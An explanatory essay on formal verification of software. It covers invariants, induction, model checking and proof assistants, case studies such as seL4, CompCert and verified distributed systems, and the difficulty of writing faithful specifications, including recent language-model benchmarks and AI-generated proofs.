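# Formal verification of safety and externality constraints: what a machine-checkable invariant can and cannot capture about real-world harms

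## What an invariant is and what proving one establishes

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system, as described, satisfies a stated property in every case the description allows. A proof covers all inputs, including those nobody thought of, whereas testing shows only how a program behaves on the inputs tried.

Most such proofs concern a rule that the system must never break, such as that two programs never write to the same file at once or that a lift never moves with its doors open. Because a machine can check rules like these, people may also want it to check the rules they care about most, such as that a system must injure no one, poison no river and leave no costs for the neighbours to pay. Whether a harm can be written as a rule that a machine can check depends on what sort of rule the mathematics accepts, which takes a few definitions to explain.

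### States, steps and invariants

A hypothetical plant discharges a pollutant into a river. Its controller, a small program, keeps a running total s of the kilograms recorded as released that day. When the operators want to release a further r kg, the controller opens the valve only if the new total would be at most 100 kg. The river normally carries 1 billion litres a day, and fish die at concentrations above 0.2 mg per litre. Releasing 100 kg into 1 billion litres gives a concentration of 0.1 mg per litre, half the lethal level, which is presumably why the limit is 100 kg.

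A state gives a value to every variable in the description; here the only variable is s. A step leads from one state to the next. If s + r ≤ 100, the controller's step changes s to s + r; otherwise s stays the same. (The description covers a single day, so it needs no reset at midnight.) The starting state is s = 0, and a state is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from there. An invariant is a statement about the state that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. It therefore holds in all reachable states, which is how *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term. The specification is the formal statement to be proved, in this case s ≤ 100. The requirement is what people want, in this case that the fish live, but nothing in the description represents the fish.

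The plant has infinitely many possible days, so we cannot prove s ≤ 100 by listing them. Induction needs only two checks. The first is that the statement holds at the start, which it does because 0 ≤ 100. The second is that any step from a state where the statement holds leads to another such state. From a state where s ≤ 100, there are two kinds of step. If the valve opens, the new total is s + r, and the guard ensures that s + r ≤ 100. If the valve stays shut, the total does not change. Both checks succeed, so s ≤ 100 is an invariant. In symbols, with I for the starting condition, T for the steps, P for the statement and P′ for the same statement about the next state, the checks are I ⇒ P and P ∧ T ⇒ P′.

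The argument does not depend on r being positive. If a faulty meter or a dishonest operator entered r = −50, the recorded total s would fall by 50, and the plant could discharge another 50 kg without breaking the rule. The invariant would still hold, because it concerns only the recorded total.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, applied the same two checks to two programs that share a buffer, one adding messages and the other removing them. He proved that the number of messages never drops below zero or exceeds the buffer's capacity. Two programs running at the same time can interleave their steps in far too many orders to test them all. Induction avoids this problem because it checks each kind of step once, regardless of which steps came before.

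### When a true statement fails the test

Induction can fail on true statements. Suppose two variables, x and y, both start at 0, and each step adds y to x and leaves y unchanged. Then x stays at 0, so "x ≤ 100" is an invariant. But the second check requires that a step from any state where x ≤ 100 lead to another such state, and it fails at x = 100, y = 1, because the next step gives x = 101. The system never enters that state, but "x ≤ 100" does not exclude it. Specialists call such a state a counterexample to induction.

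Adding the fact y = 0 to the original statement makes both checks succeed. The combined statement holds at the start, and the step changes nothing from any state where x ≤ 100 and y = 0. A statement that passes both checks is an inductive invariant, and adding a fact in this way is called strengthening the original statement.

Using k-induction, which assumes that the statement held in the last k states instead of only the last one, does not help here. For any k, a run that starts at x = 101 − k with y = 1 satisfies the bound in k states and then violates it. The general reason, given in *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015), is that the properties people want to prove often fail in states the program cannot reach, and k-induction alone does not separate those states from the reachable ones. A failed induction is therefore not evidence that the system breaks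 the rule.

Much of the work is in finding the missing fact. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley compares two small programs that both start with x = 1 and y = 1, and the goal in each is to prove y ≥ 1. In the first, each step adds 1 to x and the old x to y. One can prove x ≥ 0 by itself and then use it to prove y ≥ 1. In the second, each step adds y to x and the old x to y. Here the two statements pass the checks only together, so the prover has to find both.

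Industrial designs are harder. Su and colleagues describe a small circuit whose two outputs always agree because two sums inside it agree. A standard tool has to express that fact as a list of conditions on single bits, and the list grows exponentially with the width of the numbers. In their tool, CIll, a language model reads the design and proposes such facts. A checker tests each proposal and returns any counterexample so the model can try again. A bad guess wastes time but cannot by itself yield a false proof, because the tool accepts nothing until the whole set of statements passes.

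### Safety and liveness

"The recorded total never exceeds 100 kg" is a safety property, which means it requires that a specified bad event never happens. The term is much narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech, and many safety properties have nothing to do with danger. Its counterpart, the liveness property, requires that something eventually happens, as in "The controller eventually answers every request." Lamport introduced the two terms together.

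*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. Every violation of a safety property occurs at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can undo it. Once s has reached 101, for example, that run has broken the rule whatever follows. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of states, because the good event may still come. An operator who has waited a year for an answer therefore cannot conclude that none will arrive. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, because "The controller answers within ten minutes" is violated once ten minutes pass without an answer.

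A safety proof relies on an invariant, while a liveness proof relies on a well-foundedness argument, which identifies a quantity that shrinks as the system runs but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of requests ahead in a queue. A useful specification generally needs both safety and liveness properties, because a controller that never opens the valve satisfies the discharge limit. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in their sense of the term, is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Their result does not cover hyperproperties, which concern the set of all a system's runs, so one run alone cannot show whether they hold.

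The definition requires only that the bad event, here a harm, be discrete, so that there is a point at which it happens. A concentration above 0.2 mg per litre qualifies. The decline of a fishery over twenty years qualifies only once someone chooses a threshold, and the mathematics provides no basis for choosing it. Alpern and Schneider themselves thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions were correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

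### Three ways to get a proof

Model checking is an exhaustive search through the states of a system. *Model Checking*, the 2009 Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, lists its ingredients as a language for specifications, a description of the system as states and steps, and a search procedure. If releases come in whole kilograms, the discharge controller has 101 reachable states, and a checker can visit them all. If it finds a violation, it prints the run that leads there, which some engineers value more than the proofs. The search gets harder as systems grow, since ten such plants side by side have 101^10 combined states, about 10^20. In the years after 1987, compact ways of storing whole sets of states made it possible to check systems of that size, and later refinements extended this to systems with more than 10^120 states. If a complete search finds no violation, the property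 holds in every reachable state of the description.

Two shortcuts change what a model checker's result means. Bounded model checking covers only runs up to a chosen length. If a faulty controller had no guard and released exactly 1 kg at each step, the first violation would come at step 101, and a search to depth 100 would miss it. Over-approximation uses a simpler model that allows everything the real system can do and more. If no run of the simpler model breaks the rule, no run of the real system does either. But a violation in the simpler model may be a false alarm, meaning a run that the real system could never produce.

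An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver searches for values that make a formula true, so to prove a claim one gives it the claim's negation, as de Moura and Bjørner (2011) explain in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*. For the step in which the valve opens, the formula combines four conditions: s ≤ 100, s + r ≤ 100, s′ = s + r and s′ > 100, where s′ is the new total. One part of the solver treats each condition as a true-or-false variable and finds a combination of truth values that fits the formula's logical structure. A second part, which handles arithmetic, checks whether any numbers fit that combination. No numbers fit here, so the solver rules out the combination, finds no others to try and reports "unsatisfiable", which means that the claim holds for every value of s and r. When numbers do fit, the solver returns them as a counterexample to the claim exactly as it was encoded.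 For "x is at most 100" in the earlier example, it could return x = 100, y = 1, which shows a gap in the induction but not a fault in the system.

Either kind of search can also end without an answer. Su and colleagues report that the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition included 46 cases that no participating tool solved.

With an interactive proof assistant, a person writes a proof and the program checks it, accepting a line only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Lamport defined a formal proof as one detailed and precise enough for a computer to check. This method covers more cases than search, since a user can prove the discharge limit for any number of plants at once, or for an arbitrary limit L in place of 100. It is also laborious. Emerson and colleagues recall that in the early days, when people constructed program proofs by hand, even a short program might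 need a long proof. Assistants such as ACL2 and PVS therefore pass routine steps to automated solvers, a practice that de Moura and Bjørner date to the late 1970s. An accepted proof means that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. We can't conclude anything about the system from an unfinished proof, because its author may have missed the argument.

### The trusted base and the form of a result

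All three methods rely on a trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. The trusted base includes the checking program, since a bug there could let a false theorem through. Many proof assistants therefore confine the checking to a small core called the kernel. Whatever found the proof is not part of the trusted base, so wrong guesses by the language model in CIll do not make a proof unsound.

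The trusted base usually also includes the match between the description and the machine. The theorem about s applies to the actual plant only if the compiled code and the processor take the steps given in the description. Emerson and colleagues want models to be "faithful", meaning that a checkable relation between the model and the system ensures that whatever is true of one is true of the other. In 2009 they judged this fairly straightforward for hardware and harder for software, because someone must first give the programming language an exact mathematical meaning. They wrote that nobody yet knew how to do it for hardware and software together at the same level of detail. A discharge controller combines hardware and software, and it also includes a flow meter.

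Every proof therefore establishes that a particular description satisfies a particular specification under particular assumptions. Leaving out any of the three overstates the result. For instance, Su and colleagues proved that two processor designs, NERV and PicoRV32, comply fully with a public set of formal checks for the RISC-V instruction set. As they state in their abstract, the proof uses substitute definitions, supplied by the set of checks, for the multiplication and division instructions. For those instructions, it establishes that the designs agree with the substitutes, not that they multiply or divide correctly.

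The assumptions need the same care. The bound s ≤ 100 requires no assumptions about the river, since it holds in both flood and drought. A theorem about the concentration in the water must assume that the meter is accurate, that the river has a given volume and that there are no other polluters upstream. The following sections examine the description, the specification and the assumptions, and how a problem in each can allow harm despite the proof.

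## What verified software has achieved and where it still failed

Engineers have proved properties of an operating-system kernel, a compiler, several distributed systems and more than a hundred software libraries. When others later searched some of these programs for faults, they found few in the verified parts and more just outside them.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first machine-checked proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Functional correctness means that the code always behaves as its specification describes, a much stronger claim than the absence of one kind of error. The seL4 kernel is small, with 8,700 lines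 of C and 600 of assembly language. It leaves device drivers, for example, to ordinary programs that run outside it.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one defines what each request to the kernel does. The second, which the team generated from a working prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code, which the team translated into the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They proved that each of the two more detailed descriptions refines the one before it, meaning that the more abstract version allows whatever the more detailed version can do.

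Refinement proofs use a form of induction. Let R be a relation between a state σ of the abstract version and a state s of the detailed one. The team had to show that whenever R(σ, s) holds and the detailed version steps from s to s′, the abstract version can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds. R is in effect an invariant that covers both systems. If the abstract description of the discharge controller counted kilograms and its code counted grams, R would be "the gram count is 1,000 times the kilogram count", and every step of the code would have to keep it true.

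Proving ordinary invariants took most of the effort. The team proved more than 150, including that no object sits at memory address 0 and that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. Some take a lot of work to prove because they concern data that the whole kernel shares. Proving that a list stays well formed, for example, requires checking the functions that edit it and every other operation that might accidentally damage it.

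The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, that every request to it eventually returns, and that no malformed or malicious request can subvert it. It requires no assumption about how other programs behave, since the model lets them make any change to the memory they can reach. But Klein and colleagues did assume that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. They also left out cache management and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and they argued only informally that the kernel's view of its own memory is consistent. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, a later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, added a proof that the binary code correctly implements the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, and a proof that the kernel enforces its access controls.

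Verifying the C code exposed 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that student projects and porting it to another processor had uncovered before verification began in earnest. The earlier proof about the design had already exposed deeper mistakes, including missing checks on user input.

Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could describe their seL4 result as a proof that the code has precisely the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts that are easier to reason about. The seL4 project's white paper calls the kernel "bug free" only with respect to its specification.

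### CompCert and the random programs

In 2009, Klein and colleagues had to trust the GCC compiler, which has bugs like any large program. In the years up to 2011, researchers tested eleven C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler.

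One of the eleven was CompCert, an optimising compiler whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. The testers found that it too produced wrong results. Six bugs were in the front end, which reads the program first and was not covered by the proof. One bug affected a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to the value of a true-or-false expression. That value is 0 or 1, so the test should always be true, but the compiled code evaluated it as false.

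Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit into the 16 bits the processor reserves for it. The description omitted this limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject such numbers, which it did. The proof was correct, but it described a processor that accepts larger numbers than the real one does.

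The testers found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, where compilers do most of their optimising, after about six years of processor time. They found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. Csmith concentrates on these stages and does little to test unusual syntax, so this result is strong evidence for CompCert's optimiser and weaker evidence for the rest of the compiler. CompCert's main developer later extended verification to some of the code that had contained the front-end bugs.

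### Three distributed systems

The same pattern appears in programs that run on many machines. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. Protocols for this are hard to implement because messages can get lost and servers can fail halfway through an operation. The team read the code and documentation, ran the systems while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets, and checked for bugs known from unverified systems.

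The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months. None was in the protocols, although they had looked there specifically and protocol bugs are common even in mature unverified systems.

Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its shim used a connection that could deliver a packet twice. A client could then see the reply to a message without seeing the message. A third bug appeared in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified part. The proof did not cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

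Two bugs were in specifications. Chapar included a check that repeated a condition the program had just tested, so the check was a vacuous specification that could never fail. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The code did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behavior, the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the guarantee they had claimed. Further proof could not settle the dispute, because both sides agreed on what the existing proof established.

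The remaining three bugs were in the tools around the verifier. In IronFleet, a build tool stopped reading the verifier's report too early and missed the line showing that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, the tool would mark any program as correct, including one that asserted something false.

The paper acknowledges that three systems and 16 bugs are too few to rely on the exact proportions. Still, the bugs were concentrated in interface components that typically have a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. IronFleet, which has the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs. More recently, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported a similar finding. Testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with random inputs revealed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language and proof assistant it was built with.

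### A true theorem and a broken Wi-Fi protocol

A protocol can also be open to attack despite a sound proof about it. When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved years earlier that an outsider cannot learn this key. In 2017 other researchers disclosed an attack in which the outsider resends one of the four messages and the device reinstalls the same key.

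Reinstalling the key resets a counter that the device uses to encrypt each packet differently. The encryption is secure only if the device never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. If a value repeats, an attacker can recover some of the traffic without learning the key, so the attack did not contradict the theorem that the key stays secret. The model behind the proof covered the exchange of messages but did not specify when the device should install the key.

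The property that failed, "no counter value occurs twice with the same key", is an ordinary safety property and no harder to write down than the discharge limit. A checker could have tested it against a more detailed model, but nobody had thought to include the property.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, few projects had the resources for this kind of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and the verification firm Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software with random inputs.

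The libraries already had fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that passes an arbitrary string of bytes to a library function, such as an image decoder, while a tool watches for crashes. Whoever writes one implicitly claims that no string of bytes makes the function crash. The tool can check only the strings it tries, and there are about 10^2408 strings of 1,000 bytes. Claude turned the tests into formal specifications, which cover every input that meets stated conditions, and then generated the proofs.

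According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), the results cover 239 entry points, the places where an outside program can call into a library. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000. That is too much for a person to read, but nobody needs to because the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler as the 2009 seL4 proof did. They do depend on a formal model of the processor and the operating system. RBC-Ukraine reports that the work so far covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs (those that contain all the library code they need) for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. Most phones and laptops use other processors, so the proofs do not cover the machine code they run.

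The property "does not crash" excludes memory errors that make the program fail, which attackers often use to take control of a machine. But it does not require correct output, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square would satisfy it.

Even so, the proof attempt exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Another depends on the order of a program's file operations. RBC-Ukraine also lists a counter that could drop below its minimum and cause a write outside the permitted memory, and a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. In total, the project found hundreds of bugs. Claude repaired the ones it found and produced new proofs for the corrected versions.

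These figures come from the two companies that did the work, and RBC-Ukraine only repeats them. Rocq does check that each proof establishes its specification, but someone else would have to check whether the specifications match the original fuzz tests and whether the models of RISC-V and Linux are accurate. It is not clear that anyone outside the two companies has done so yet.

### Properties in the program's own terms

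All the properties in these cases concern the program itself. They include whether a pointer refers to a valid object, whether a compiled program gives the same answer as its source, and whether two servers agree about the order of requests. Each can be stated entirely in terms of memory contents, outputs and messages, which the formal description already contains.

This also explains why the proofs needed so few assumptions about the outside world. Klein and colleagues let user programs do anything, and a fuzz test accepts any bytes. Because these assumptions permit everything, they cannot turn out to be false. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs where the proofs did need a definite assumption about the surroundings, for example that the network delivers each packet exactly once.

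If the river's flow can fall to almost nothing, no discharge limit above zero will always keep the concentration below the lethal level. A proof that the fish survive therefore has to assume that droughts never exceed some severity, and it holds only if that assumption is true.

The seL4 kernel lets software outside it decide which programs should get memory. This made the proof easier, because Klein and colleagues had to prove only that the allocation mechanism works, and not, in their words, "that the user-level policy makes sense". The theorem therefore does not cover what the memory is used for.

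Even among properties that concern only the program itself, some are harder to specify than others. "Does not crash" applies to almost any program and can be stated without knowing what the program is for. Logic bugs break a rule specific to the software's purpose, as when a database returns the wrong rows, and often nobody has written that rule down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

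In that study, a language model, Claude Mythos 5, searched older versions of four programs for 21 known logic bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model found 11 by reviewing the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also gave it the invariant that each bug violated. When it attempted informal correctness proofs instead, it found 8 without the invariants and all 21 with them.

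Newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025, which inflates all these scores. This does not obviously explain the gap, since both versions of the test used the same model. A more serious problem is that the researchers supplied the exact rule that the bug broke, which hints at where to look. Someone verifying new software must first think of the rule. Even so, the models can evidently infer many unwritten rules from the code, roughly half of them in this test.

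### The cost of proof

The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and its proof took about 20. About nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. The proof script came to 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take about six person-years. They considered this cheap compared with conventional high-level security certification, which would give less assurance and, by an industry rule of thumb, cost $87 million for a program of that size.

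Language models have changed these figures in stages. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project. By October 2026, Claude was generating proofs for 123 libraries.

This comparison is uneven, though, because the seL4 team proved that a kernel does everything its specification describes, while the library proofs mostly show that certain functions do not crash. A fairer test of the new methods would be to prove functional correctness for a program as complex as seL4 and count the hours people spent on it.

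Such a count would also have to include the specification. In the seL4 project, the abstract specification took about four person-months out of a total of more than 20 person-years. For the libraries, developers had already written the fuzz tests, so that project started with most of its specifications. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must generally specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it. As proofs take less effort, that step becomes a larger share of the work, and a proof checker cannot check whether it was done well.

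## Writing a specification that says what was meant

A proof checker compares a program with a formula, so someone first has to turn what people want into that formula. This can go wrong even when the requirement is one short sentence. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting a list. An obvious specification is that the output must be in increasing order, but a verifier would then accept a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

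The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the input's items. If it requires only that the same values appear in both lists, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose an item. A better specification requires that out[i] ≤ out[j] for all positions i < j, and that every value occurs equally often in the input and the output.

For a list of numbers, exactly one output satisfies both conditions. For a list of customers sorted by surname, there may be several, because two customers named Smith can appear in either order. Someone who has already sorted the list by first name would want the program to keep that order, while someone else might not care. The request to "sort the customers by surname" leaves this open, so whoever writes the formula has to decide whether to require that the program keep the existing order.

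### Too weak, too strong or vacuous

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a formal specification faithful if it accepts exactly the input-output pairs that people would accept as correct. A specification is too weak if it accepts a pair that people would not, since an incorrect program can then pass. It is too strong if it rejects a pair that people would accept, since a correct program can then fail. A specification can have both faults. It is vacuous if a system satisfies it for a trivial reason.

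The discharge controller illustrates all of these. "No single release exceeds 100 kg" is too weak, because ten releases of 50 kg satisfy it. "The recorded total stays below 100 kg" is slightly too strong, because it rules out a controller that stops at exactly 100 kg, which the limit allows. "Whenever the recorded total exceeds 100 kg, the controller alerts the regulator" is vacuous, because the total never exceeds 100 kg. A controller with no alarm satisfies it, but in a list of verified properties it would look like a second layer of protection.

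Many specifications have two parts, a precondition that describes the valid inputs and a postcondition that describes the correct outputs. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a sorted list for a number and returns its leftmost position, or −1 if the number is absent. A postcondition that requires only that the number appear at the returned position is too weak. In a search for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it would accept the position of the last 20 as well as the first. A postcondition that does not allow −1 is too strong, because it rejects the correct answer when the number is absent.

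Mistakes in a precondition affect the proof in the opposite way. If the precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before, it excludes every list with a repeated number. The proof still succeeds, but the program may do anything with those lists. If the precondition omits the requirement that the list be sorted, a correct program may fail to verify, because fast search methods do not work on unsorted lists. The second mistake is easier to notice, since a failed proof prompts someone to look for the cause.

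### Systems with no natural specification

Some mistakes of this kind come from haste, and more time would fix them. But Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that for most software, nobody could write a complete and coherent specification on any budget. Galois is a research company whose clients ask it to verify large existing systems. The article says that a verified version of the GCC compiler would be absurdly expensive but possible, because researchers know roughly what theorem they would have to prove, whereas nobody can state the theorem for a web browser.

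According to the article, the most useful specifications tend to use fairly simple mathematics, help people reason about the system, and describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users tend to agree on them, and they tend to change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have specifications like this, and they are also the programs that people have verified successfully.

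Other systems tend to have many partial descriptions that contradict one another. Some clients have given Galois a two-slide presentation as their specification, and others a 7,000-page requirements document. When Galois reported that a system did not match its documents, clients might reply that the difference did not matter, or that they had changed the behaviour six months earlier.

The article's main example is PDF, which proved hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard and many working readers. Users tend to blame the reader when a file does not open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, each a little differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not classify most of the files as either good or bad. It spent several years on a formal specification with the association that maintains the standard, but the result matched neither what existing readers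 do nor what they ought to do.

The kind of program does not determine whether specification succeeds, since parsers are on the list of successes and a PDF reader has to parse its files. PDF lacked agreement about what its specification should say. The seL4 team designed their kernel and wrote its specification in the same project, so they could settle any disagreement themselves. A PDF specification has to account for readers and documents that other people have already made. The list may also grow, since Galois acknowledges that even the "natural" cases depend on half a century of work on specification methods.

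The argument is also weaker against partial specifications. The Rust compiler guarantees that a program in the safe part of the language has no memory errors, whatever its purpose, and a PDF reader could have this guarantee too. The proofs for 123 libraries covered similar properties.

Requirements about harm rarely have the features that Galois lists. For example, "the river stays healthy" has no clear boundary, and the plant's owners, the anglers and the regulator may disagree about what it includes. "The recorded total stays at or below 100 kg" has all the listed features, but only because it leaves out what they might disagree about.

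### How well language models write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a model could write specifications, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model read each problem in English and wrote a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The researchers then ran each specification on concrete cases.

Some cases came from the contest's official tests, and others from "hacks", inputs that competitors write to break one another's programs. If Codeforces rejected a hack as invalid, the precondition had to reject it too. If the hack was valid but the attacked program gave a wrong answer, the postcondition had to reject that answer. On average, each problem had 158 cases that the specification should accept and 76 that it should reject, and the model had to get every one right.

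Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because they often wrote code that Verus could not read. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the researchers had tested its specifications only on valid cases. On nearly a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted every valid case but also at least one invalid case. The model could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 such problems in which each input had a single correct output, and the model wrote a working Python program for 153 of them.

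A specification can pass its tests and still not capture the requirement. Suppose two numbers must have no common factor above 1, but the specification requires only that they are not both even. It correctly rejects 4 and 6 and accepts 8 and 15, but it wrongly accepts 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3. Tests that include no such pair would not expose the mistake.

Unlike contest problems, bug reports usually do not state inputs and outputs exactly. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents formal specifications for 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from too few points. The specification requires the bounding box to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch at least one. Without the second condition, a box a thousand times too large would pass.

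The team then gave the same issues to Claude Opus 4.8. It resolved 85.0% of them unaided and 95.1% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against that, it did no better than unaided. The correct specification may have helped partly because it described the problem more clearly than the bug report did.

Other language models audited the specifications that Opus 4.8 had written by looking for counterexamples, and 56% passed. Those that failed were usually too weak because they covered only part of the required behaviour. The paper also reports that 51% of the specifications for resolved issues and 92% of those for unresolved issues failed the audit. These rates cannot describe the same set as the 56%, because any mixture of them would leave at most 49% passing. It seems safest to conclude that roughly half of the specifications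 were faithful.

Correct specifications were possible partly because the tasks were small. A typical fix changed two functions and 14 lines, and Ma and colleagues could consult the known fix and its tests while preparing the specifications. This is compatible with Galois's argument, because someone had already decided how the software should behave in each case and the formula recorded that decision.

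### Inferring a rule that nobody wrote down

Anthropic's test on 21 known logic bugs concerns an earlier step, which is working out the rule. Claude Mythos 5 found all or nearly all of the bugs when the researchers supplied the broken rule, but about half at most when it had to infer the rule from the code. Anthropic calls the implicit rules that these bugs break "invariants", although strictly speaking, a rule that a program breaks is a specification it fails to meet, not an invariant of that program.

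Automated tools did badly even with the rule. Model-assisted fuzzing found one bug. Symbolic execution calculates the inputs that would lead a program down a given path. In that trial, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two. Neither method found any bugs without the rule.

Help Net Security describes the grading, which affects how much this reveals about specification. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. A bug counted as found if an input produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions of the program. The researchers assumed that any model that found such an input had reasoned correctly about the rule, but they did not grade a written statement of it. A model could therefore have succeeded with only a vague idea of the rule, or understood it well and failed to build the right input.

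The test therefore shows that a correct rule is very useful for finding bugs. It gives only indirect evidence that models can infer such rules, and no evidence about whether models can translate the rules faithfully into formulas. The test also used the repaired programs as the standard of correct behaviour, so the developers had already decided what they intended.

Models seem to be getting better at the task. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Recall of the older bugs explains part of this improvement, but there were nine bugs that no model recognised when asked about them without the code. Of those nine, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

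### Ways to check a specification

One way to expose a weak specification is to check whether it accepts programs known to be wrong. Ma and colleagues required each of their reference specifications to reject the code from before the fix. They also changed one operator at a time in the correct code and required the specification to reject most of the resulting versions. Language models then tried to write other incorrect programs that the specification would accept.

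The same technique finds a gap in the specification s ≤ 100. Suppose releases are never negative and someone changes the plus sign in the controller's update to a minus sign. Each release then lowers the recorded total, so the total never exceeds 100 kg and the plant can discharge without limit. This controller satisfies the specification because the specification does not require s to equal the sum of the day's releases. Deleting code can also reveal a vacuous property. If the controller still satisfies the alarm property after someone removes the alarm, the property was not testing the alarm.

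Some altered programs should pass. For example, changing ≤ to < in the controller's guard makes it refuse a release that would bring the total to exactly 100 kg, but the altered program still respects the limit. A person therefore has to decide which passing programs reveal a gap in the specification. This method also cannot detect a specification that is too strong, because one that rejects every program would reject all the broken ones. For this reason, Ma and colleagues also checked that the correct program passed.

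Example runs can expose both faults. An engineer picks an input and output, decides whether the specification should accept them, and checks whether it does. The result applies only to the cases tried, and someone has to know the right answer for each, which is often the difficult part. When Galois asked clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, a typical reply was that they had not thought about the situation. Any answer they then gave was a new decision, so the example could not test the specification against what they had already intended.

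One way to check that a formal statement means what was intended is to translate it back into plain language. In claimcheck, one language model describes the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list. The formal statement has the right form but the wrong index, so the first model describes the result as every element except the last, which makes the mismatch easy to see.

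Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a formal statement. Of these, 362 came from textbook programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The others were mathematics competition problems in three proof assistants. Each faulty pair was a correct pair with an error introduced on one side, so a model might score well just by detecting edits. To prevent this, about a third of the pairs contained edits that left the meaning unchanged. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs still passed the verifier.

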